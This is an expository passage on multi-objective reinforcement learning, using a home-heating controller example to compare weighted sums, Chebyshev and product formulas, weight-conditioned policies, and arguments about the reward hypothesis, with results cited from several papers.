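A very large weight can reproduce a strict priority order only if the designer knows the objectives' ranges. For one kelvin-hour to outweigh any energy saving in the heating example, its weight has to exceed 18 kWh. If a colder winter widened the energy range to 60 kWh, the weight would have to exceed 60 kWh.

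In their robot-steering method, Jia and How recalculate the weight at every adjustment instead. Consider a delivery robot that must avoid impassable kerbs and should stay off lawns where possible. Let g be the kerb cost of a planned path, f the lawn cost, and ∇g and ∇f their gradients, which point in the direction in which each cost rises fastest. The method moves the path in the direction opposite to

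∇f + λ∇g, with λ = max( (φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|², 0 )

where φ is the required rate of decrease in kerb cost. Suppose φ is 1, |∇g|² is 4 and ∇f·∇g is −2, so avoiding the lawn would push the robot towards a kerb. Then λ is 3/4, just enough to make the kerb cost fall at the required rate. If avoiding the lawn already lowers the kerb cost fast enough, λ is 0.

The robot then chooses among 16 adjusted paths. It keeps those within 0.1 of the lowest kerb cost, narrows these to paths within 0.05 of the lowest lawn cost, and then to paths within 1.5 metres of the best progress. Each tolerance is in the units of its own cost, so nobody has to compare metres of lawn with kerb risk.

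Jia and How tested this on 60 simulated deliveries, three times per method. The weighted sums were the best three of 12 settings they tried on a few of the routes.

| | No steering | Weighted sums | Priorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful deliveries | 44.3 | 49.7–51.0 | 56.0 |
| Lawn crossed per trip (m) | 9.2 | 6.3–6.8 | 2.6 |
| Failures at high steps | 12.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 2.0 |
| Distance driven (m) | 27.2 | 27.4–27.7 | 36.9 |

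The priorities worked better on every measure except distance. The robot drove about 9 metres further per trip, which is predictable when avoiding lawns ranks above making progress. It failed on 12 of 180 trips, three times because it had moved to a spot that scored well locally but had no passable way out. On short robot-arm tasks, where penalties vary less between episodes, a well-tuned weighted sum did just as well, though the priority method needed much less tuning.

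Tolerances have a subtler weakness, which they share with min-max scaling: adding a path that the robot doesn't take can change which path it chooses. Suppose path A has a kerb cost of 0.12 and crosses no lawn, while path B has a kerb cost of 0.05 and crosses some. With a tolerance of 0.1, both are close enough to the lowest kerb cost, so the robot chooses A because it avoids the lawn. If path C is added, with no kerb cost but more lawn than B, the lowest kerb cost falls to zero. A is then outside the tolerance, and the robot chooses B.

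### Chebyshev formulas

The Chebyshev formula, also spelled Tchebycheff, scores a policy by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point z:

maximum over objectives i of wᵢ · |Vᵢ − zᵢ|

The best policy has the lowest score. In the heating example, the ideal point is 2 kWh and 2 kelvin-hours, the best achievable value of each. Dividing each shortfall by its objective's range gives these figures:

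| Policy | Energy shortfall | Discomfort shortfall | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| High | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Medium wins with equal weights, and with any weight on discomfort between 0.31 and 0.62 if the two weights sum to 1. (If only averages matter, the mixture of Low and High still beats it.)

The formula depends on units as much as a weighted sum does. With no scaling and both weights at 1, High ranks first when energy is in kilowatt-hours, but Medium ranks first when it is in megajoules. The designer has to choose the weights, the scaling and the ideal point. When Van Moffaert and colleagues introduced the formula to reinforcement learning, they set the ideal point slightly beyond the best value seen so far, so it moved during training.

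Qiu and colleagues prove that positive weights can select every Pareto-optimal policy, even if policies must be deterministic. But the formula can also select a policy that could be improved on one objective without worsening another. For example, a policy that used 12 kWh and left 25 kelvin-hours of discomfort would tie with Medium, which uses less energy, because discomfort alone determines both scores. Roijers and colleagues use a version that adds a small multiple of the total shortfall, which would break the tie in Medium's favour.

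The maximum also makes training unstable. At any moment only the worst objective affects the score, so the agent gets no signal about the others, and the worst objective can change abruptly. A smooth version replaces the maximum with

μ · log Σ exp( wᵢ(zᵢ − Vᵢ) / μ )

where the Vᵢ are returns to maximize. With a small μ this behaves like the maximum, and with a large μ it ranks policies like a weighted sum. In the heating example with equal weights and scaled ranges, Medium wins at μ = 1 but not at μ = 10. The designer therefore has one more number to choose, and it can determine whether the formula finds unsupported policies at all.

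*Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Murillo-González, Ali and Liu, 2026) compared these formulas on a robot that had to find objects while limiting its exposure. The plain Chebyshev formula reached a hypervolume of 0.122, compared with 0.199 for a weighted sum and 0.200 for the smooth version at μ = 10. The plain formula can represent every trade-off, but it scored lowest because the agent couldn't learn well with it.

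The proposed method adjusts μ during training and reached 0.291, but most of that gain seems to come from a separate step that removes conflicts between the updates for different objectives. The method scored only 0.187 without that step, and 0.290 with it when μ was fixed at 5.

### Multiplying gains over a reference point

Another formula multiplies the improvements over a reference point, such as the results of the old thermostat:

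(E₀ − E) × (D₀ − D)

where E₀ and D₀ are the reference values. John Nash proposed a product of this kind in 1950 as a solution to bargaining problems. Switching to Fahrenheit multiplies every policy's score by 1.8, so the ranking survives even though nobody has set an exchange rate. The choice of reference point, however, can make any of the three heating policies win:

| Reference point | Low | Medium | High |
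|---|---|---|---|
| 25 kWh, 50 kelvin-hours | 230 | 375 | 240 |
| 100 kWh, 100 kelvin-hours | 5,880 | 6,750 | 7,840 |
| 21 kWh, 80 kelvin-hours | 760 | 605 | 78 |

There is still an exchange rate, but it varies with the outcome because it equals the gain in energy divided by the gain in comfort. With the first reference point, a kelvin-hour is worth 2.3 kWh at Low, 0.6 at Medium and 0.1 at High. This variation makes sense if comfort matters most in a cold house, but less sense if the reference point is arbitrary.

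The product is also positive for policies that are worse than the reference point on both objectives. A policy that used 30 kWh and left 60 kelvin-hours would score (−5) × (−10) = 50 against the first reference point, which looks like an improvement. A designer has to exclude such policies separately.

Products can also be hard to learn from, because when one factor is zero, changes in the others have no effect. The driving score in the experiments by Girgis and colleagues multiplies several yes-or-no safety checks by an average of other qualities, so a single violation reduces it to zero. Training with GRPO directly on that score lowered it from 0.651 to 0.612.

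### Why nonlinear formulas are harder to learn

With a weighted sum, an agent can ignore past discomfort, because each additional kelvin-hour adds the same penalty regardless of what came before. If the day's penalty includes 0.012 × discomfort², the first kelvin-hour adds 0.012 kWh and the fortieth adds 0.95. The best action at 8 p.m. then depends on how cold the house was that morning, and the agent can't tell that from the current temperature. The usual Bellman equation doesn't account for this history, so the agent has to track its rewards so far.

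Tracking accumulated discomfort makes the problem larger. A controller with 1,000 states has 41,000 if it also tracks discomfort from 0 to 40 in whole kelvin-hours. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that with discounting, the agent also has to track the time step, because the same reward counts for less the later it arrives.

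Many algorithms store the average return vector for each action and apply the utility formula to that average. This can give the wrong answer when the utility of each episode matters. In one example, utility is twice the first objective minus the product of the other two. One action gives (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and both are worth 9, but their average, (7, −3, −3), is worth only 5. The other action always gives (8, −3, −3), which is worth 7, so an agent that stores averages prefers it. With learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one of the training runs settled on this worse action.

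Nonlinear formulas are also more sensitive than weighted sums to errors in the estimated returns, which Q-learning tends to overestimate. Adding the same error to every option doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks them, because all the totals rise equally. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues tested this on ten routes from a version of Deep Sea Treasure. As the error grew, a rule with a time threshold chose wrongly almost every time, and the Chebyshev formula was wrong less often than that rule but more often than the weighted sum. In one case the threshold was 13 time steps and a route took 14. An error of 2.5 put the route within the threshold and moved it from eighth place to first.

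*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* points out that an agent that tracks past rewards needs them for as long as it operates, whereas an ordinary agent needs them only while it is learning. A heating controller can easily keep measuring its rewards with a thermometer and an electricity meter, but this is harder for a robot whose training rewards came from motion-capture equipment or thermal cameras in a laboratory.

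The proposed solution is to train a model that predicts the rewards and use its predictions after deployment. This can fail when rewards are random, because the model predicts the average reward instead of the one the agent received. In the earlier task, tracking past rewards raised the agent's average utility from 2 to 4. The first reward there is (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, the agent can then add (4, 0) or (0, 4), and its utility is the smaller of the two totals. A reward model predicts (2, 2) for the first reward in both cases, so the agent has to guess which reward to add, and its average utility falls back to 2.

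A safe option worth (3, 3), if available at the start, would now be the better choice, but an agent trained on true rewards would not have learned to take it. A designer who knows the true rewards will be unavailable in operation should therefore train the agent on the model's predictions from the beginning of training.

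## Training one policy for every weighting

Most of the methods so far fix a set of weights, a limit or a formula before training. That is awkward when preferences vary or nobody knows them yet. A company may sell the same heating controller to thousands of households with different exchange rates, and one household's rate may change when electricity gets more expensive. Training a separate agent for each rate takes a lot of computation, and residents may not know what they want until they see what is possible. A weight-conditioned policy is a single policy that takes the weights as an input, so a resident can change them after training.

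### The training loop

Training such a policy usually goes as follows:

1. Draw a set of weights at random, such as 0.7 on energy and 0.3 on discomfort.
2. Give the network these weights along with the current state.
3. Let the agent act, and store each step with its vector reward.
4. Score the steps with the weighted sum, and train the network to choose actions with higher weighted returns when it receives these weights.
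5. Draw other weights, score the stored steps again and train the network on those scores too.

The last step works because the weights affect what the agent does but not how the house responds. Suppose an hour of heating uses 1.5 kWh and leaves 0.8 kelvin-hours of discomfort. That hour scores −1.29 with the weights above and −1.01 with the two weights swapped. The agent can learn from both scores without running the heater again. This requires an algorithm, such as Q-learning, that can learn from actions chosen under different weights. Terekhov and Gulcehre's method instead collects new episodes for each set of weights.

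If the agent has run Low for weeks, its stored steps contain few evenings in a warm house, so reusing them with new scores can't teach it to run High well.

### When the weights keep changing

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) studies agents whose weights change while they are learning. In its test problem, Minecart, a cart mines two ores and sells them at a base while trying to save fuel. The weights are the ore prices and the cost of fuel, and the best behavior depends on which of seven regions of weight space they fall in.

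Their network predicts a vector of returns for each action. It trains on every stored step twice, once with the current weights so that it adapts quickly, and once with randomly chosen earlier weights so that it doesn't forget. They also added a second store of experience that keeps episodes whose returns differ widely from one another, because an ordinary store discards the oldest episodes first and soon contains mostly behavior suited to recent weights.

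Abels and colleagues measured regret, the gap between the best possible weighted return and the one the agent got. When the weights moved gradually, regret near the end of training averaged 0.07 for the weight-conditioned network and 0.26 for a network that trained only on the current weights. When the weights jumped every 50,000 steps, the second store cut the weight-conditioned network's regret from 0.18 to 0.07.

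### Envelope Q-learning

The network in Minecart can't directly use a good plan found under one set of weights to improve its behavior under another. *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) addressed this with envelope Q-learning.

Let Q(s, a, w) be the network's prediction of the vector return from taking action a in state s and then following its policy for weights w. After a step with reward r that leads to state s′, the older update trains the network towards

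y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, w), where a\* maximizes w · Q(s′, a, w)

The envelope update also searches over the weights given to the network:

y = r + γQ(s′, a\*, w\*), where a\* and w\* maximize w · Q(s′, a, w′) over all a and w′

The requested weights w still decide which plan is best, but the plan can come from any other weights w′.

Suppose the requested weights are both 0.5, and the plan the network has learned so far for those weights is worth (−12, −14) for the rest of the day. While training with more weight on comfort, it has found a plan worth (−15, −3). Under equal weights, the first plan scores −13 and the second −9. The older update uses the first plan, while the envelope update uses the second because it scores higher. In practice, the algorithm searches only a random sample of weights.

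Yang, Sun and Narasimhan prove that, with exact calculations, repeated envelope updates converge to the correct weighted value for every set of weights. They also compare the envelope update with the older one on several tasks, averaging over five runs. In the fruit-tree task, an agent chooses a path to one of 64 fruits, which contain different amounts of six nutrients. Each fruit is optimal for some weights. The coverage score combines the share of optimal fruits that the agent finds with the share of the fruits it finds that are optimal.

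| | Older update | Envelope update |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit tree, coverage | 0.914 | 0.987 |
| Fruit tree, average shortfall in weighted value | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Restaurant booking dialogue, weighted score | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| Super Mario, weighted score | 163 | 321 |

The Super Mario scores varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 147 for the envelope update. On Deep Sea Treasure, the two updates had almost equal coverage, at 0.994 and 0.989. This version of the game was altered and had a convex front, so it didn't test whether either update could find unsupported policies.

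A trained network can also help identify unknown weights. The researchers froze the network, gave it a task with a single score, and searched for the weights that earned the highest score. They ran five tests in Super Mario, each counting only one objective, and the largest inferred weight was on the correct objective in three of them.

### Uniform sampling depends on the units

Many methods draw weights uniformly from all those that sum to 1, so the choice of units affects what the agent practises. Let v be the weight on discomfort, so energy has weight 1 − v. The exchange rate is v/(1 − v), so the tie between Low and High at 0.474 kWh per kelvin-hour falls at v = 0.32. High is best above that, which covers 68% of the weights. If discomfort is recorded in kelvin-minutes instead, Low's 40 becomes 2,400 and High's 2 becomes 120. The tie moves to v = 0.008, and High is best for 99% of the weights.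 The agent then gets almost no practice at running Low.

Sampling weights uniformly amounts to guessing the exchange rate between discomfort and energy. Half the draws put more weight on discomfort than on energy, so with discomfort measured in kelvin-hours, a kelvin-hour counts for more than 1 kWh in half the draws. With discomfort measured in kelvin-minutes, a kelvin-hour counts for more than 60 kWh in half the draws, and few residents would value it that highly.

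A designer can instead sample the exchange rate directly. If residents' rates plausibly lie between 0.1 and 2 kWh per kelvin-hour, drawing the rate log-uniformly from that range selects High 48% of the time. The result is the same in any units, provided the designer converts the range along with the data.

Units also affect how the network learns. Envelope Q-learning first minimizes the sum of squared prediction errors across objectives, then shifts to minimizing errors in the weighted total. Recording discomfort in kelvin-minutes instead of kelvin-hours would multiply its part of the squared error by 3,600. Terekhov and Gulcehre warn that maximizing the average weighted return favors objectives with larger numbers. They rescale the rewards using running estimates of each objective's mean and variance, so the exchange rates between objectives can drift during training.

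### Choosing which weights to train on

An algorithm can work out which weights are worth testing instead of sampling them at random. Optimistic linear support tests the extreme weights first, then moves to corner weights, where the best policies found so far tie. Among the corner weights, it first tests the one with the most room for improvement.

In the heating example, training on energy alone gives Low, and training on discomfort alone gives High, each with a cost of 2. The two policies tie at the corner, v = 0.32, where both have a cost of 14.2. Plotted against v, the lowest possible cost never falls below the straight line between two known optimal costs. The best policy at the corner must therefore have a cost of at least 2, so the possible improvement is at most 12.2. Training there finds no better policy, so the algorithm stops after three runs.

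The 2026 paper *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* shows that the weights for which a given outcome is optimal form a convex set, and that solving the problem at this set's extreme points, or corners, is enough. However, the number of corners can grow quickly with the number of objectives. Yang, Sun and Narasimhan considered the method computationally intractable with more than three objectives, so they left it out of their fruit-tree and Super Mario comparisons.

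Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a language model on the weights it currently handles worst. Their method, MAESTRO, puts the weights into the prompt as an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". Each round has four steps:

1. Draw weights for eight prompts from an adjustable distribution, and let the model respond.
2. Rank the responses on each objective, and score each response by the weighted sum of its ranks.
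3. Shift the distribution towards weights that led to low scores.
4. Draw weights for 64 more prompts from the new distribution, and train the model on the weighted sum of its rewards.

The second step uses slightly smoothed ranks because an objective with larger numbers would otherwise dominate the choice of weights. The average rank is the same for every objective, so a score is low when a response ranks poorly on the objectives its prompt emphasized.

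MAESTRO matched or beat three fixed distributions of weights, both for trading harmlessness against helpfulness and for trading humor against helpfulness. Of the three, the one that favored balanced weights was the best for the first pair but the worst for the second. MAESTRO also had the highest hypervolume on all three pairs of objectives tested. Training it took 9 GPU hours, compared with 102 for training a separate model at each of 11 weightings.

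The ranks make only the choice of training weights less sensitive to scale. The model still trains on the original rewards, so the exchange rate implied by "80% harmless" still depends on the scales of the two reward models.

### Does the policy follow the weights?

A weight-conditioned policy may miss good trade-offs, or it may produce them but return the wrong one for the requested weights. Hypervolume doesn't measure the second failure because it is calculated from the outcomes alone, without the weights that produced each one.

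*GraphAllocBench* therefore adds an ordering score. In its 19 problems, an agent divides a city's resources among competing demands. The score measures whether an objective's value rises as its weight rises, using a rank correlation rescaled from 0 to 1. Another measure gives the share of the agent's outcomes that none of its other outcomes dominates.

These measures can give very different results from hypervolume. Pareto Set Learning had the highest hypervolume on most of the main problems, but on three problems with five objectives, only 16%, 9% and 22% of its outcomes were undominated. On three problems with 100 resources and 100 demands, the benchmark also compared a standard network with one designed for graphs. The table shows averages over five runs.

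| Problem | Hypervolume, standard (millions) | Hypervolume, graph (millions) | Ordering, standard | Ordering, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | 3.6 | 14.2 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 6b | 4.2 | 14.6 | 0.87 | 0.70 |
| 6c | 7.9 | 33.7 | 0.82 | 0.54 |

The graph network found much better outcomes but followed the weights less closely. If 0.5 on this scale means no correlation, as the usual rescaling implies, the network's behavior on problem 6c barely depended on the weights in the intended way.

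Changing units doesn't affect the ordering score, but a policy can get a perfect score while using the wrong exchange rate. If the controller for which energy times discomfort always equals 80 treated every requested rate as four times its actual value, it would use twice as much energy as it should. Its ordering score would still be perfect, because more weight on comfort would always bring more comfort.

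The Pareto flow policy from Yang and colleagues (2026) shows a similar conflict. It learns from 1.8 million recorded demonstrations in six simulated robot tasks. Its network learns to turn random noise into a sequence of movements, guided by the requested weights. The network first trains on 70% of the recordings, good and bad, and then on the best of these. A third stage can adapt it to new weights or robots in 1,000 training steps.

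Across 36 comparisons with the previous best method, the policy after two stages improved hypervolume by a median of 1% and the evenness of its coverage of the front by a median of 29%, so its main benefit was filling gaps. But in one test with a hopping robot, the second stage raised hypervolume from 20.1 million to 20.8 million and lowered a score for how well the policy followed the weights from 0.92 to 0.56, even though the stage was meant to raise that score.

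That score also depends on the objectives' units. It subtracts the weights from both the outcome the policy achieved and a reference outcome, then compares the directions of the two resulting vectors. Rescaling one objective changes both directions, so the score means little unless the objectives already have comparable scales.

Expected utility, another common measure, averages the weighted return over many requested weights. Consider a heating controller that ignores the weights and always runs High, tested on uniformly drawn weights:

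| Discomfort recorded in | Weights for which High is best | Average cost above the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Kelvin-hours | 68% | 36% |
| Kelvin-minutes | 99% | 0.1% |

Changing the unit makes a controller that ignores the weighting it is given look nearly perfect. To avoid this, an engineer can test the controller at a fixed list of exchange rates, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1 kWh per kelvin-hour, and report energy and discomfort separately for each.

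### Mixing models or keeping a few

With language models, another option is to train one model per objective and mix them afterwards. Ramé and colleagues introduced this approach, called Rewarded Soups, in 2023. As Lee and colleagues describe it, the method starts from the same model each time, trains one copy for each reward, and averages the copies' internal parameters θ:

θ(w) = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂

A user can then request any mixture without more training. But a network's behavior isn't a linear function of its parameters, so averaging the networks for Low and High could give something like Medium or a controller worse than both.

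The mixing proportions aren't exchange rates either. Multiplying the harmlessness reward by 20 doesn't change which model is the most harmless, so if each copy trains only on its own reward, the half-and-half mixture stays the same. This protects the method from arbitrary units, but the only way to find out what trade-off a mixture makes is to test it.

A provider could also keep a few models and give each user the most suitable one. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2026), in *Many Preferences, Few Policies*, propose a method called PALM for choosing them. It aims for a small set, or portfolio, that contains a nearly optimal model for every weighting w. At least one model π in the portfolio must satisfy

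value of π at w ≥ (1 − ε) × best possible value at w − δ

where ε and δ are the accepted losses. PALM first lays out a grid of weights, spaced by ratios except near zero. It then uses the models trained so far to calculate the lowest and highest possible values of the best result at each grid point. If an existing model is provably close enough, PALM skips that point. Finally, it removes models that the others make unnecessary.

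Kim and colleagues prove a limit on the portfolio's size, but in practice the portfolios were small:

| Task | Objectives | Points in grid | Points optimized | Models or settings kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 |
| General assistant | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 |
| Answer quality | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 |

The safety and assistant experiments combined existing models during text generation, so they needed no new training for each point. With the same number of models kept, PALM generally had a smaller worst loss than methods that used evenly spaced or random weights. PALM optimized more points than those methods before choosing which models to keep, but it also generally beat a version that used an evenly spaced grid and optimized a similar number of points.

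Evenly spaced weights can produce redundant models. In one example, when asked whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, the model with weights of 0.5 and 0.5 gave nearly the same answer as the one with 0 and 1. PALM instead selected 0.70 and 0.30, which gave an answer different from those at both extremes.

### Which limits remain

Taking the weights as an input doesn't let a policy trained on linear weights return Medium. Envelope Q-learning and MAESTRO optimize a weighted sum for each request, so their ideal behavior still jumps from Low to High at 0.474 kWh per kelvin-hour. PALM has the same limit. Low and High already form a complete portfolio for the heating controller, because one or the other is best at every weighting.

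In *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026) replace the weighted sum with the smooth Chebyshev formula, which depends mostly on the largest weighted shortfalls from an ideal point. They prove that when policies may randomize, each set of positive weights has exactly one best vector of average returns, and every Pareto-optimal vector is best for some weights. The best vector also changes gradually with the weights, as long as no weight gets too close to zero. These proofs cover problems with finitely many states and actions, but not the neural networks used in larger tasks.

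Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Measure the policy's current average returns, J.
2. Calculate temporary linear weights. Objective i gets a weight proportional to ωᵢ · exp(ωᵢ(Iᵢ − Jᵢ)/τ), where ωᵢ is the requested weight, Iᵢ the ideal value and τ the amount of smoothing.
3. Improve the policy on that weighted sum, with a penalty for moving far from the previous policy.

An objective that falls behind gets more weight in the next round, so the policy can settle between Low and High. In a small test with four states and 100 requested weightings, linear weights reached only the corners of the front, while this algorithm covered the space between them.

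Kubo and colleagues then compared six methods on eight larger tasks, with eight seeds each. Their method had an average rank of 1.75 for hypervolume, compared with 4.25 for linear weights and 4.12 for CAPQL, which adds a bonus for randomness. For expected utility, its average rank was 3.12, compared with 3.88 for linear weights, but the confidence intervals overlapped. In such tasks the ideal point has to come from data, and the formula still depends on units.

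The guarantee also concerns averages, so it doesn't help residents who care about each day separately. Even with the formula, GraphAllocBench's agents struggled on fronts that were both non-convex and disconnected.

Learning from recordings is another way to reach unsupported policies. The Pareto flow policy imitates recorded behavior instead of maximizing a weighted sum, so it could reproduce Medium if the recordings included it. Pareto Conditioned Networks, which Reymond and colleagues introduced in 2022, go further by taking the desired outcome as input, so a resident could ask for 10 kWh and 25 kelvin-hours without setting an exchange rate. Terekhov and Gulcehre note that this method can handle non-convex fronts but doesn't suit environments where chance affects the outcome. A recording from an unusually mild day might show 5 kWh and 10 kelvin-hours, but copying its actions on a freezing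 day wouldn't produce the same result.

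## Arguments for and against a single scale

A weight-conditioned policy lets residents delay choosing an exchange rate, but somebody still has to set one before the heater runs. Some researchers conclude that all goals ultimately reduce to a single scale. Others reply that combining objectives too early loses information, or that some objectives have no correct exchange rate.

### The reward hypothesis

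Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, argued for a single scale in the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of any goal or purpose as maximizing the average total of a single-number reward. In 2021, Sutton, David Silver, Satinder Singh and Doina Precup went further in *Reward is Enough*, arguing that maximizing reward is enough to explain intelligence. In a reply, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley quote the paper's view that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. They also report that after a talk they gave in 2015, Sutton remarked that "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem".

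Roijers and colleagues read the hypothesis less literally. On their reading, a heating controller can have two objectives, but a designer can always convert the problem to one with a single reward in two steps. The designer first picks a formula that turns each policy's value vector into one number, then finds a reward whose average total equals that number for every policy. Either step can fail, and objections to a single scale often concern only one of the steps.

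### Five axioms

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out exactly what the hypothesis requires. They start from a person's preferences between histories, which are full sequences of what happens and what the agent does. These preferences also cover lotteries over histories, such as a 30% chance of a warm, expensive day and a 70% chance of a cold, cheap one. They prove that a single reward, added up step by step, matches these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern introduced the first four in the 1940s, and Bowling and colleagues added the fifth.

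| Axiom | In plain words | Who rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two options, one is better or they are equally good | People who think some values can't be compared |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Almost nobody in this debate |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, doesn't change which is better | Designers who limit averages or apply a curved formula to them |
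| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B | Designers who rank objectives in strict order |
| Temporal γ-indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the gap between them by a factor that depends only on that step | Designers for whom the value of a kelvin-hour depends on the day so far |

The first four axioms guarantee a utility function u, which gives every history a number so that the better of two lotteries always has the higher average. The fifth lets a designer break that number into steps. If t is the first step and h is the rest of the history, then

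u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h)

This has the same form as the Bellman equation. Without the fifth axiom, a designer could still define the reward for a step as the change in utility that the step causes, but calculating that reward could require the whole history.

Scoring policies by their averages can easily violate independence. Suppose a designer scores each heating policy by its average energy plus 0.012 times the square of its average discomfort, with lower scores being better. High scores 20.0 and Low scores 21.2, so High is better. Mixing each policy half and half with High reverses the ranking. High mixed with itself still scores 20.0, but Low mixed with High averages 11 kWh and 21 kelvin-hours, which gives a score of 16.3. A limit of 20 kelvin-hours on average discomfort causes a similar reversal. High beats Low because Low breaks the limit, but running Low on two days in five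 and High on the rest beats running High every day, because it meets the limit with only 12.8 kWh.

Such violations often come from looking at too short a history. If a battery or a monthly exposure limit lets days offset one another, the residents care about the whole month. A designer can then give each month a utility based on its totals, and ranking lotteries by their average utility satisfies independence.

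Continuity fails when one objective has strict priority. If comfort always comes before energy use, a day with 2 kelvin-hours of discomfort and 10 kWh is better than one with 2 kelvin-hours and 20 kWh, which is better than one with 40 kelvin-hours and 2 kWh. Continuity requires some lottery between the best and worst days to tie with the middle one. No lottery does, because any chance of the worst day, even one in a billion, makes the average discomfort higher than the middle day's. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's finding that dropping continuity leads to utilities that are vectors, whose components are compared in order of priority. It shows that optimal policies for such rewards keep many of the convenient properties of the single-reward case, while optimal policies under constraints do not.

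This is a coherent way to reject a single scale, but few people have such preferences. Anyone who drives to a shop accepts a tiny risk of a crash for a small benefit, so some break-even risk exists for that person.

The fifth axiom rules out many ordinary preferences. Suppose a day's score is its energy use in kWh plus 0.012 times the square of its discomfort in kelvin-hours, and lower scores are better. Heating in the evening uses 5 kWh and prevents any discomfort, while leaving the heater off uses no energy and causes 20 kelvin-hours of discomfort. After a comfortable morning, the day scores 5 with heating and 4.8 without, so leaving the heater off is slightly better. After a morning with 10 kelvin-hours of discomfort, the scores are 6.2 and 10.8, so heating is much better. The preference between the two evenings therefore depends on the morning, even though the morning is the same for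 both. As with other nonlinear formulas, the designer can fix this by adding the discomfort so far to the state.

Objectives with different discount factors also break the fifth axiom. Suppose comfort a day away counts half as much as comfort now, and energy a day away counts nine-tenths as much. Heating that provides 10 points of comfort and uses 8 points of energy is worth 10 − 8 = 2 points today. The same heating planned for tomorrow is worth 5 − 7.2 = −2.2 points. The agent would therefore plan to leave the heater off tomorrow, but turn it on when tomorrow came.

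### A single scale without a weighted sum

A designer can accept a single scale and still reject linear scalarization. The table lists four kinds of scale, each requiring more than the one above it.

| What receives a number | Cost formula for the heating controller | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Each policy | Average energy + 0.012 × (average discomfort)² | Completeness and transitivity |
| Each day | Energy + 0.012 × (that day's discomfort)² | Independence and continuity as well |
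| Each hour | Energy + a constant × (degrees outside the comfortable range)² | All five axioms |
| Each unit of each objective | Energy + 0.3 × discomfort | All five axioms and a constant exchange rate |

Scoring each day this way selects Medium, which no weighted sum of energy and discomfort selects. Any standard algorithm can use the reward from the hourly formula, although one hour at four degrees too cold counts for more than four hours at one degree too cold. The hourly formula is linear in squared degrees but not in degrees, so whether a reward counts as a linear sum depends on what the designer chose to measure.

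The classic argument for adding comes from Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, and concerns people in a society. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, state the theorem with three conditions:

1. Each person ranks lotteries by the average of a utility function, U₁ to Uₙ.
2. The group also ranks lotteries by the average of a utility function, U.
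3. If every person finds two lotteries equally good, so does the group.

It follows that U is a weighted sum of U₁ to Uₙ, plus a constant. By condition 3, the group's utility for a lottery depends only on each person's average utility. In a half-and-half mixture of two lotteries, each person's average utility is halfway between their averages in the two lotteries. The group's utility is also an average, so it must lie halfway too, and only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property for every mixture.

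Applying the theorem to a heating controller means replacing the people with "energy" and "comfort". Someone who thinks energy and comfort can't be compared will reject condition 2, which assumes that the overall ranking is complete. Even someone who wants a single scale may doubt condition 3. Suppose one plan makes half of all days cheap and warm and the other half expensive and cold, while a second plan makes half of all days cheap and cold and the other half expensive and warm. Energy and comfort each have the same average utility under both plans, so condition 3 requires indifference between the plans. But a resident who can tolerate a high bill or a cold house, but not both on the same day, would prefer the second plan.

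The theorem also leaves the designer to choose the weights, and guaranteeing that they are positive requires a stronger version of condition 3. The theorem doesn't require utility to be proportional to the measured amount. The utility of comfort could fall with the square of the discomfort, so Harsanyi's argument supports adding utilities but doesn't establish whether every kelvin-hour should count the same.

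Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for reinforcement learning. If a rule ranks policies by their average returns on several rewards, and an ordinary reward with the same states and actions produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum of the original rewards produces it too. Therefore, except in trivial cases, no such reward is equivalent to strict priorities, maximizing the worst objective, counting how many thresholds a policy meets, or maximizing one objective once another has reached its threshold.

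This result assumes that the reward must rank every policy correctly. Skalse and Abate point out that for any single deterministic policy, some reward makes it optimal. For example, Medium is optimal if the controller gets a reward of 1 for each step on which it does what Medium would do. But the designer has to know Medium already, and this reward doesn't rank Low and High as the residents would. The reward also has to rank imperfect policies well, because training in complex tasks rarely finds the exact optimum.

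### The case for vector rewards

Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley begin with safety. *Reward is Enough* describes an agent that earns one point for each round pebble it collects, and might learn to use tools, persuade people and found a corporation to get more of them. This reminded Vamplew and colleagues of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment about a machine that pursues paperclips regardless of the harm to people. They would add objectives for safety, law and ethics. This is a good reason to measure more things, but a weighted sum can include them all. The pebble reward goes wrong because it gives everything except pebbles a weight of zero. Keeping the objectives separate helps more with another problem, which is that enough pebbles can outweigh any finite harm when the weights are constant.

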